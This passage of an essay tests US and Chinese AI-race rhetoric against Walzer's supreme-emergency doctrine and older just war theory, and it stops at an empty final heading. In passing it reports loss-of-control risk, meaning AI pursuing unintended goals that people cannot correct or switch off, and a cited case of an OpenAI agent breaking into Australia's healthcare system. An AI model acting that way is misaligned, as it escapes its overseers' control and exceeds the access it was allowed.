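# When the United States and China Both Claim an AI Emergency

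## What an emergency claim is and what it is meant to permit

An emergency claim is a government's assertion that a threat to the nation's survival permits measures that would otherwise be wrong. The classic examples come from wartime. In the 2020s some American politicians, executives and writers began to make a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that China might build an overwhelmingly powerful system first and that the United States might not survive that as a free nation, so it had to race. A Chinese official could say the same about the American program. If both governments made this argument sincerely, their emergency claims would be symmetric, meaning that each would rest on the other side's program and be supported by the same kind of reason.

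It is unclear how far China is making its own emergency claim yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American race narrative that President Trump himself repeats, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, however, many politicians and defence planners in both countries believe that the winner will dominate the world.

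Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most such tasks. AI systems already do part of the engineering of their successors, and if they did more of it, each generation could arrive faster than the last. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason to think a small lead could become a very large one.

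A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to overpower its rivals, including their deterrent forces. Rendall and colleagues collect analysts' proposals for how AI could provide one. It might locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a rival unable to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could do this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead.

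Loss of control is a separate danger. An AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Unlike a decisive advantage, which would harm the country that lost the race, loss of control could harm everyone, including the winner.

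### Supreme emergency

Winston Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" to describe Britain's position early in the Second World War, and the political theorist Michael Walzer developed it into a doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The rules of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, and Walzer argues that they bind even soldiers whose cause is just. He allows a political community to override them only when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

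Ordinary defeat is therefore not enough to justify the exception. Walzer describes defeats ranging from a small loss of territory or face to the surrender of independence and the exile or murder of millions. He does not say exactly where on that scale the exception begins, but he thinks Nazi rule lay beyond any plausible line.

His example is the British bombing of German cities. France fell in the summer of 1940, and for two years Hitler's armies won almost everywhere. Bomber Command was the only offensive weapon Britain had. Its crews could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study indicated that, of the planes that managed to attack their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The crews could find a city but could not reliably hit a factory in it. In November 1940 Bomber Command received orders to aim at the centre of a city, and by early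 1942 its instructions were to aim at built-up areas, not at docks or aircraft factories. The policy killed some 300,000 Germans over the whole war, most of them civilians.

Walzer calls the decision a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He accepts it for the years when Britain had no other way of fighting back, but he does not accept the later raids. By July 1942 Churchill was saying that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other possibilities. Most of the civilians killed by the bombing died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer judges that there was no moral justification for their deaths.

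The doctrine differs from the more common view that a better cause justifies looser rules. Walzer rejects that "sliding scale" because it gradually erodes the rights of innocent people. On his account, their rights remain fully in force even when a government overrides them, and the leaders who do so bear the guilt. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists think even this concedes too much. Lund (2011), by contrast, defends the exception as "tightly cabined" in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*.

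Nazism threatened all of Europe, and Walzer asks whether a danger to one nation alone would also count as an emergency. He is inclined to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". If the answer were no, a government could not justify racing to develop AI by appealing to its own country's survival alone.

The permission can also run out while the program continues. Scientists pressed President Roosevelt for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In November 1944 they learned that Germany had made little progress. Walzer writes that this discovery ended their supreme emergency but not the project, and the United States went on to drop the bombs on Japan.

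### Declared emergencies

A national emergency is a legal status that a government declares in order to use special powers, and it need not be a supreme emergency.

In *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* (2009), the legal philosopher François Tanguay-Renaud distinguishes an emergency from a declaration of one. An emergency is a situation with a risk of serious harm and a need to act urgently against it, and whether one exists generally doesn't depend on what a government says. A declaration brings another legal order into force, and the powers it grants can depend on the type of emergency. Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, a pandemic or a natural catastrophe gives the government a short list of powers, while war gives it wide discretion. Tanguay-Renaud lists China's constitution among the many legal texts that provide for formal declarations. The formality serves to warn the people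 whom the new powers affect and to alert the institutions that should keep those powers in check.

A president who declared a national emergency over electricity for data centres, for example, would gain legal powers, but the declaration would not settle whether the nation's survival was at stake. Tanguay-Renaud would also ask whether the government could have coped under ordinary law and whether its measures went further than the danger required. A supreme emergency could exist before anyone had declared an emergency.

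### The race argument

The emergency argument for an AI race has five steps:

1. The rival may reach a decisive advantage first.
2. This would end our political community or its freedom.
3. Only racing can prevent it.
4. A political community may do what it must to survive.
5. So we may set aside constraints that we would otherwise respect.

Much of this argument is already in print. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and says the technology is "a matter of national security, and the United States must win". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing and reconstructs the usual case for it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it gives a decisive advantage, national security depends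 on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or probably will. If this argument from self-interest works, it shows that racing would be prudent, but not that a government may wrong anybody along the way. That further conclusion needs premise 4, the claim about what survival permits.

Premise 1 is qualified by "may", but Walzer's first condition requires the danger to be imminent. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races*, a forum post criticizing the race argument, begins with the thesis only that an AI technology could give a superpower a decisive advantage. One can accept that and still think the danger is distant. Respondents to the 2023 survey put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts have since shortened their estimates to within a decade. Even a decade is less imminent than the threat to Britain in 1940, when an enemy army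 was across the Channel.

An advocate of racing can reply that closeness should mean the time left to act, not the time until the harm occurs. If an intelligence explosion took only months, a government that waited for visible danger would have waited too long. Walzer's discussion of a related question, when a state may strike first, gives this some support. He looks for an intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk, but he does not require that an attack be about to begin. He also says, however, that the military preparation typical of an arms race does not count as such a threat unless it breaks an agreed limit. A rival's large AI budget would therefore not meet his standard, though evidence that the rival meant to use its lead for conquest might.

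Premise 3 is a strong claim because "only" rules out every alternative, and people who want America ahead can doubt it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats preventing autocratic dominance through AI as essential, but advises the leaders of any American government project to accept that racing may not be a workable way to prevent it, and to keep the option of giving up the goal of building AGI quickly. Walzer holds that if there is even a reasonable chance of averting the evil another way, the government must take that way.

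### The constraints at stake

A race would strain safety testing before any other constraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a definition in which a racing state avoids anything that may slow its own frontier development and accepts some loss of safety for speed.

Another is public consent. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper lists a growing public backlash against an unregulated AI race and its data centres, alongside the shortage of elite engineers and the limits of the capital markets. A government that believed it was in an emergency would be tempted to treat that backlash as another obstacle to overcome.

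Countries outside the race would also share the consequences of a loss of control, or of a war between the United States and China, though they had no say in the decision to race.

The last limits are those on sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will stop it with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. In peacetime, most people would call such a strike an act of war.

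Apart from the strikes, these measures look milder than bombing a city, because a government that shortens a safety test does not intend to kill civilians. But the risk falls on far more people, including the racing country's own citizens. Walzer does not allow a government to shift risk onto innocent people merely to make its own struggle safer. In a later essay, which Tanguay-Renaud quotes, he adds that the measures must not "produce an even worse disaster". He ranks only the destruction of humanity as a worse loss than the death of a political community. If racing raises the chance of losing control of superintelligence by enough, step 5 would not follow even if premises 1 to 4 were all true. Nobody can currently calculate how much is enough, and advocates of racing would add that a rival who raced alone might lose control too.

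### Exchanging the two countries

The five steps don't name a country, and they give the American argument if "the rival" is China and "we" means the United States. With the roles reversed, they give a Chinese argument that the United States could reach a decisive advantage first, that this would end China's political community or its freedom to govern itself, that China can prevent this only by racing, that a community may do what it must to survive, and that China may therefore set aside its own constraints.

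Premise 1 is just as plausible when Beijing makes the argument, and may be more so, since American leaders say that their country is ahead. Premise 3 is the same for either country. So is premise 4, a general principle about political communities; Walzer doubts that it entitles large nations and small ones to different things. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether the idea of supreme emergency applies neutrally, so that our enemies might use it too.

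An American reader is likely to object to Premise 2. Americans usually fear that an authoritarian state would abolish elections and entrench totalitarian control over the world, and many would deny that their own country would do anything comparable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two arguments. The first is that the world would be better off if a liberal democracy won. The second is that any state is in grave danger when an opposing state can dominate it, whatever the opponent's form of government. China cannot simply adopt the first argument, but an emergency claim about national survival needs only the second, which a Chinese government can make as well as an American one.

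To be sincere, a government must also believe its claim on the basis of evidence and not be using it as a pretext. Pretexts are a real possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by pointing to the race with China. An appeal to national danger that also saves the speaker money deserves closer scrutiny. If one side's claim is a pretext, only one genuine claim remains and the puzzle about symmetry disappears.

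A sincere claim in this sense requires more than fear. Walzer treats Israel in the weeks before the June 1967 war as an almost classical case of "just fear", because foreign observers agreed that the country was in danger and Egypt's president intended to endanger it. Walzer asks a leader considering extreme measures to study the situation closely, get the best advice available, look for alternatives, and take a view of the danger that is not "hysterical or self-serving".

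A government can come close to that standard and still be wrong. Early in 1940 Churchill argued for mining Norwegian waters to cut off German ore shipments, and he invoked a supreme emergency to override Norway's rights as a neutral. Walzer accepts that the British estimates of the damage to Germany were honest, and Hitler shared them. But Walzer denies that there was an emergency, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain was hoping for a quick victory, not trying to escape defeat. The British laid the mines on April 8. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore kept reaching Germany for the rest of the war.

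## What Washington and Beijing each claim

The United States has been in a declared national emergency over rival countries' technology, including their AI, since August 9, 2023. President Biden declared it in Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). The order is probably the closest thing in American law to an emergency claim about Chinese AI, but his claim is fairly narrow.

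### An emergency about investment

In his order, Biden found that "countries of concern" were following long-term strategies to advance technologies critical to their armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance and cyber operations. The annex lists China, along with Hong Kong and Macau. The order covers semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technology, and AI. Biden's examples of the danger were more sophisticated weapons, codebreaking, and other uses that could bring "military advantages". He also wrote that these countries remove the barriers between civilian and military industry to achieve military dominance.

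None of this amounts to a claim that the United States might not survive as a free nation. Biden did find "an unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security" of the country, but the law he was using, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires a president to find such a threat before using its powers. A president who wanted to restrict investment under that law would have to write much the same sentence whether he feared conquest or only better Chinese radar.

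The measures are modest too. Biden told the Treasury Department to invite public comment and then write rules that require Americans to report some investments in the three fields and forbid others. He reasoned that American investors bring managerial help, contacts, prestige and easier access to further financing as well as money. Treasury can seek civil penalties, force the sale of a forbidden investment, and exempt a deal that serves the national interest. The order burdens American investors and the Chinese companies they would have funded, but it doesn't authorize anyone to skip safety tests or sabotage data centres.

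A declared emergency of this kind lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Biden renewed this one in August 2024 with a Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2024). President Trump renewed it the same way in August 2025 and again on August 3, 2026 (*Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2026). His latest notice keeps Biden's reasoning and much of his wording, and adds nothing about superintelligence or a race.

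Tanguay-Renaud's question of whether the government could have coped under ordinary law now has a partial answer. In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which puts parts of the Treasury program into statute and adds some new requirements and authorities (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump renewed the emergency eight months later anyway. He may have had a sound legal reason, since the rest of the program may still depend on emergency powers. But Congress had been considering limits on investment in China since 2016, and ordinary legislation was evidently available for the parts it enacted.

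### Dominance and the Manhattan Project

American officials have used stronger language outside the emergency order. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only make recommendations to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The comparison implies that survival is at stake, because fear of a German bomb drove the original project. Still, a government can want such a program's money, priority and central direction for a technology it considers very important but not a matter of survival.

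In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It treated American technological dominance as a national security imperative and predicted broad economic and military benefits for the country with the largest AI industry. Dominance is a demanding goal, because a country can be secure without it. The predicted benefits do not show that anything less than dominance threatens the nation's life. To show that, the administration would also have had to argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that second place leaves a country at the winner's mercy.

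Trump invoked the Manhattan Project again in November 2025 in Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. He described a race for global technology dominance and called for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the wartime program. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a research platform that connects its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up discovery. It does not direct anyone to build AGI, so it is much milder than the commission's proposal.

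The president's statements of September 2026 are blunter. While leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. The slogan does not specify what the losing country would lose. The second statement is hard to reconcile with a claim of emergency, because it implies that he expects to win. Walzer found no emergency in the Norwegian case for a similar reason.

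Trump's supporters could answer that the U.S. lead needs protecting. On that view, the emergency would begin only if the United States slowed down enough for China to pass it, and determining how much slowing that would take requires evidence.

The head of the Central Intelligence Agency came closer to describing AI as a threat to survival. In an open letter of August 2026, reported by Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted him as comparing AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" and calling them "almost like a doomsday device". As Sanders quotes them, these remarks concern the models themselves, whoever builds them, so taken literally they describe a danger from American models too.

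### Regulation as the thing to give up

Rivalry with China matters most in American policy when officials argue against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds it in the statements of both governments and companies. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In the same speech, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

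In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Proponents of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The moratorium did not become law.

This resembles step 5 of the race argument, the setting aside of constraints. But someone who claims an emergency concedes that the measure would be wrong in normal times, and Vance did not. He thought heavy regulation was a mistake with or without China, so by his own reasoning he needed no emergency to justify opposing it. An official making an emergency claim would say that safety rules were right in principle, that dropping them would wrong the people they protect, and that the Chinese program left no choice. Walzer thinks leaders in an emergency should talk like that, but American officials mostly haven't.

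Abiri disputes the security case on its merits. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a country which gives up its safeguards for speed gets only a short lead in return. But a two percent gap also supports premise 1, that China could plausibly get to a decisive system first. The narrowing gap makes it less likely that either country could hold a large lead for years, unless an intelligence explosion broke the pattern.

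### What Chinese leaders say they are defending

China's leaders have treated AI as strategic for about as long as their American counterparts. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and links it to economic strength and national security. In 2016 Xi Jinping had called dependence on others for core internet technology China's greatest hidden danger. Both statements express serious worries about weakness, but neither includes a claim that an American AI system would end China's independence.

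The official remedy is what the Party calls the "new whole-nation system", in which the state directs money, laboratories and companies toward a technology it has chosen. China built its atomic bomb under an earlier version. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to use the system for AI. He said in the same session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and must remain safe and controllable.

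In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee went further. Its recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies. The phrase is about industrial policy, although out of context it sounds like a claim to emergency powers. The listed technologies include integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. An extraordinary measure for machine tools is presumably a very large subsidy or an unusual degree of state coordination, not permission to do wrong. AI depends on integrated circuits, but the committee treated AI itself mainly as something to spread through the economy.

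Xi has spoken most sharply about American restrictions. In March 2023 he said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. When he met Biden in California that November, he said that stifling China's technology would deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. A year later, in Lima, he told Biden that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development.

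The Chinese Foreign Ministry had made the same complaint in August 2023 about Executive Order 14105, in which the US president declared an emergency over Chinese technology. Within a day or so of the order, the ministry accused Washington of using security as a cover for economic coercion and of wanting to deny China its right to develop.

Beijing comes closest to speaking of survival when it discusses China's political system. Its May 2025 national security white paper treated political security, meaning above all the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system, as the foundation of national security, and complained of outside efforts to contain China. An official could build on this to claim that American superintelligence threatens China's survival because it would let Washington bring down the Party, though the white paper did not make that argument. Whether this would count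 as a threat to the nation's survival is debatable, because Walzer's exception protects a political community, not whoever governs it.

| Statement | Danger named | Survival of the nation? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14105 and its renewals, 2023–2026 | Chinese military and intelligence advantages | No |
| American review commission, 2024 | Failing to acquire AGI first | Only by analogy with the atomic bomb |
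| AI Action Plan and Genesis order, 2025 | Loss of technological dominance | No |
| Trump, September 2026 | Losing a race that he says America leads | Left open |
| China's 2017 AI plan | Falling behind in a strategic technology | No |
| Five-Year Plan recommendations, 2025 | Weakness in core technologies | No |
| Xi on technology restrictions, 2023–2024 | Denial of the right to development | No, but he calls it a red line |
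| China's security white paper, 2025 | Threats to Party rule and sovereignty | Survival of the political system, without a claim about American AI |

Both governments invoke security in a similar tone, but their objections differ. Washington objects to China's technological progress, while Beijing objects mainly to what Washington does to slow that progress, such as the controls on chips and investment. The American statements therefore come closer to treating the other country's AI as a threat in itself. The two positions would be symmetric only if officials in Beijing said that American AI would endanger China even if every export control were lifted.

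### Whether Washington acts as if it believed it

A government's actions are better evidence of what it believes than its statements. If the United States government thought the nation's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence, it would presumably keep the best chips away from China. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They conclude that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

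A government frightened of AI would also keep the people who understand it. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, set out to dismiss every federal employee still on probation. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant losing most of the government's AI staff, including those who worked on AI safety.

Supporters of the chip sales reply that China is easier to stay ahead of if it depends on American hardware than if it is forced to build its own. They might be right, and governments also act inconsistently for ordinary reasons, since departments disagree and companies lobby. But Britain in 1940 was not selling aircraft engines to Germany to keep the Luftwaffe dependent. The American record looks more like rivalry with a large trading partner than a fight for survival.

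One reason may be that few people in power take superintelligence literally. Rendall and colleagues, citing the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If they are right, many officials who talk about winning the AI race mean something more familiar, such as gaining market share, building better weapons and controlling technical standards. These officials could be sincere without claiming that there is an emergency.

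### Who promotes the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and hopes to turn victory into lasting dominance, and concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, much of the urgency of premise 1 in the American argument comes from what Americans tell one another about China's intentions.

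AI companies have described a competition with foreign rivals. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Both submissions responded to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, so the companies were giving advice on policy that would apply to them. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it was important to take actions that speed up American innovation "and slow geopolitical rivals".

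*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, studies technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues rely on it when they write that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. They compare the situation with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They acknowledge that some of the people who describe a race probably believe in it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

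A claim can be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. Shipbuilders in Edwardian Britain wanted to sell battleships, and Germany was in fact building them. The lobbying evidence is relevant to how much weight a government should give the companies' testimony. Advice from a company that would gain from looser rules needs independent confirmation before it meets Walzer's standard. That confirmation is especially important on a question like China's intentions, where the public evidence is thin and the companies claim special insight into the technology.

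According to Abiri, both the United States and China reason that they must outrun an adversary, and this limits how far each is willing to regulate AI at home. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is specific to superintelligence and lasting dominance. A Chinese official can worry that regulation will cause the country to lose its place in the AI industry without believing that whoever builds superintelligence will rule the world.

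### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

The absence of public evidence of a Chinese race makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a leadership that had decided to race might well say nothing. The Manhattan Project was secret, and an observer in 1943 who judged by public statements would have concluded that the United States had no interest in atomic bombs. An American intelligence agency might also know things that academics don't. But secrecy limits the American claim too, because a government that appeals to secret evidence of an emergency asks its citizens to accept the exception on trust, and the history of exaggerated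 threats gives them some reason to hesitate.

There is also public evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, set out a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, calling AGI a certainty and only the starting point. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on its own to assist them, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, a little over 50 billion dollars, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has also said that his company's goal is AGI. NBC News reported in October 2025 that some people in the United States were beginning to pay attention to such talk, and Rendall and colleagues cite that report as a contrasting view.

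Wu's speech is good evidence that some people in China are interested in superintelligence, but weaker evidence that the government is. American companies make similar announcements, which nobody treats as statements of official policy. Wu was also speaking at his company's cloud-computing conference, to customers he wanted to impress.

The line between company and state is less firm in China, though, so someone who thinks China is racing could treat Alibaba's stated ambition as evidence of the government's. Abiri cites research by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push the big technology companies toward core technologies, including AI. If the government can steer Alibaba in that way, it has at least tolerated the company's ambition. But a government can tolerate an ambition without adopting it as a national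 goal, let alone claiming that the nation's survival requires it.

The case that China is racing would be much stronger if Beijing placed its leading laboratories under military secrecy, gave one of them most of the country's advanced chips, or began to describe American superintelligence as a threat to China's independence. For now, the evidence suggests only that Chinese companies want to build very advanced AI and that the government wants China to be strong in AI and free of foreign chokepoints. No public text shows the leadership claiming that the American program threatens China's survival.

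### The same words for the opposite policy

On December 2, 2026, Senator Sanders told the Senate that AI itself was a national emergency. In prepared remarks that his office published, he described AI as an "unprecedented threat to our economy, our society and the future of humanity" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*). He wanted Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

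Sanders's speech had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). In it, he said that AI could escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). Biden's Executive Order 14105 does have the legal status of an emergency, but it claims no threat to human survival.

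To argue that the danger was near, Sanders cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's healthcare system, which he called the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. The break-in supports the narrower point that people already have trouble keeping some AI systems within bounds, though it is far less severe than extinction.

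Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. The bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies stop developing advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. His office describes it as a way to hold the leading companies to their word, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Sanders made a claim about survival, but strictly speaking it was not an emergency claim, because he did not ask for an exception to the normal process. The bill is ordinary legislation that needs votes in both chambers, and he plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

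His reasoning is nevertheless close to that of the people who want to race. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him as granting that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but adding that he "would rather be safe than sorry". An advocate of racing could likewise say that Beijing may have no plan to reach superintelligence first, but that it is better to be safe than sorry. Both positions favor drastic action against a possible catastrophe before anyone can be sure it will happen. Since both appeal to caution, the choice between them depends on which catastrophe is more likely, how bad each would be, and whether acting against one makes the other more probable.

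The technology industry usually answers proposals like Sanders's by saying that the United States must keep developing AI to stay ahead of China. An American ban would not bind Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Sanders had shown some awareness of this problem in April 2026, when he convened American and Chinese researchers to publicly discuss AI's risk to humanity. One of them was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Xue's presence does not commit Beijing to a ban. But an adviser to the Chinese government could discuss loss of control at an event in the US Capitol because the danger does not require either country to be the other's enemy.

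## Whether both sides can be justified at once

Neither government has yet made the full emergency claim about the other's AI. If both did, and each believed its claim on good evidence, whether both could be right would depend partly on the difference between a justification and an excuse. Parkin (2014), in *Pacifism, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Tragedy*, explains that a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies having done wrong, while a person who offers an excuse admits the wrong but denies some or all of the responsibility.

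What the other side may do depends on whether an act is justified or merely excused. A murderer may not shoot the police officer who is trying to stop him, because the officer is justified. But most people think a person may defend himself against someone who attacks him by an honest mistake. If the American claim were justified and the Chinese claim merely excused, China might have a duty to tolerate some American measures, but the United States would have no such duty.

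### One side at most

The theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the law of war in 1539, while Spain was conquering the Americas. In *The Second Relectio*, he argues that a war can be just on both sides only through ignorance. Someone who fights for a just cause is innocent, and killing the innocent is unlawful. If both sides had a just cause, neither could lawfully kill the other, so neither could lawfully fight. At least one side must therefore be in the wrong. A side that could not have discovered its mistake, a condition Vitoria calls invincible ignorance, is free of sin, but its cause remains unjust.

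He expected such mistakes to be common, writing that princes seldom go to war in bad faith and "nearly always think theirs is a just cause". He concludes that a prince's belief in his cause is not always enough. The prince must also examine his reasons with great care, listen to those who oppose the war on grounds of fairness, and consult people who speak without anger or greed.

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg applied a similar idea in 1949 in the Ministries case, a trial of senior German officials. The judges held that there can be no self-defense against self-defense, so a state that starts an aggressive war cannot call its own fighting defensive once the victim resists.

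Vitoria would probably have rejected both emergency claims. He recognizes only one cause for starting a war, a wrong already received. Panizza (2005), in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili’s De Iure Belli*, adds that theologians of Vitoria's school did not count fear of a rival as a wrong. Training a powerful AI system does not in itself wrong anyone. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre to prevent superintelligence, China would have the just cause. Stealing a company's model might count as a wrong, though Vitoria says slight wrongs do not warrant war.

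His argument is about killing, however, and much of what a racing government does is not directed at its rival. Two countries can both shorten their safety tests without either having to attack an innocent party. The contradiction that Vitoria found therefore applies much better to two countries sabotaging each other than to two countries rushing. The Nuremberg formula has a different weakness, because it requires knowing who attacked first. The judges of 1949 knew that Germany had, but in the AI race Beijing could name the American chip controls of October 2022 as the first hostile act, and Washington could name China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI.

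### A contest between equals

Alberico Gentili, an Italian who taught law at Oxford, thought that a war could be just on both sides. According to Panizza, his argument in *De Iure Belli* (1598) starts from the fact that sovereigns have no judge above them. A dispute between them can go to court only if both agree, and otherwise they settle it by war. Gentili compared war to a duel and traced the Latin word for war, *bellum*, to *duellum*, a contest of two. Duellists are equals, and each side needs only a plausible claim against the other. The theologians had thought of war as punishment, with the just side as judge. Gentili's belligerents are more like parties to a lawsuit, who can both argue in good faith although only one will win.

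Gentili's view fits two emergency claims well, since no court can rule on whether China or the United States is in mortal danger. But his standard is easy to meet, because almost any government can produce a plausible claim. He also drew on a humanist tradition that accepted pre-emptive strikes and even wars for glory. England and Spain were at war when he wrote, and Panizza observes that he never failed to uphold the English case.

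Thomas Hobbes reached a similar result in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that where no common power keeps the peace, each person is at liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive, and that sovereigns are in the same position toward one another. Everyone has this liberty equally, so nobody has a duty to yield.

Hobbes offers a way to avoid Vitoria's contradiction, which depends on the assumption that if one side is in the right, the other must not resist it. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius assumed the same in 1625, when he denied that one person could be right to do something and another right to stop them. But a liberty to do something is only the absence of a duty not to do it. Two shoppers may both reach for the last loaf on a shelf, and neither has to stand aside, though only one can get it. If the permission to survive is a liberty of this kind, both governments can have it.

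A serious drawback of this view is that it leaves bystanders with no rights that a frightened government must respect, because Hobbes extends the liberty to anything a person judges necessary, including the use of other people's bodies. A government that relied on Hobbes would be denying that any rules applied, whereas Walzer's leaders claim an exception to them. Hobbes did add that people must seek peace as far as they have any hope of obtaining it.

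Walzer keeps a limited form of equality for soldiers. Lazar (2017) explains in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* that Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides may kill each other whatever their governments are fighting for. One of his reasons is that they usually have similar motives, such as loyalty, trust in their leaders and a belief that their country is under threat. Engineers in an American and a Chinese laboratory could be equals in this way too. The philosopher Jeff McMahan and other critics reply that merely posing a threat does not make anyone lose the right to life. The Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy threatened the Germans there, but on the critics' view this gave the Germans no right to kill them. If the critics are right, neither government may do harm merely because the two AI programs endanger each other.

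### Justified by the evidence

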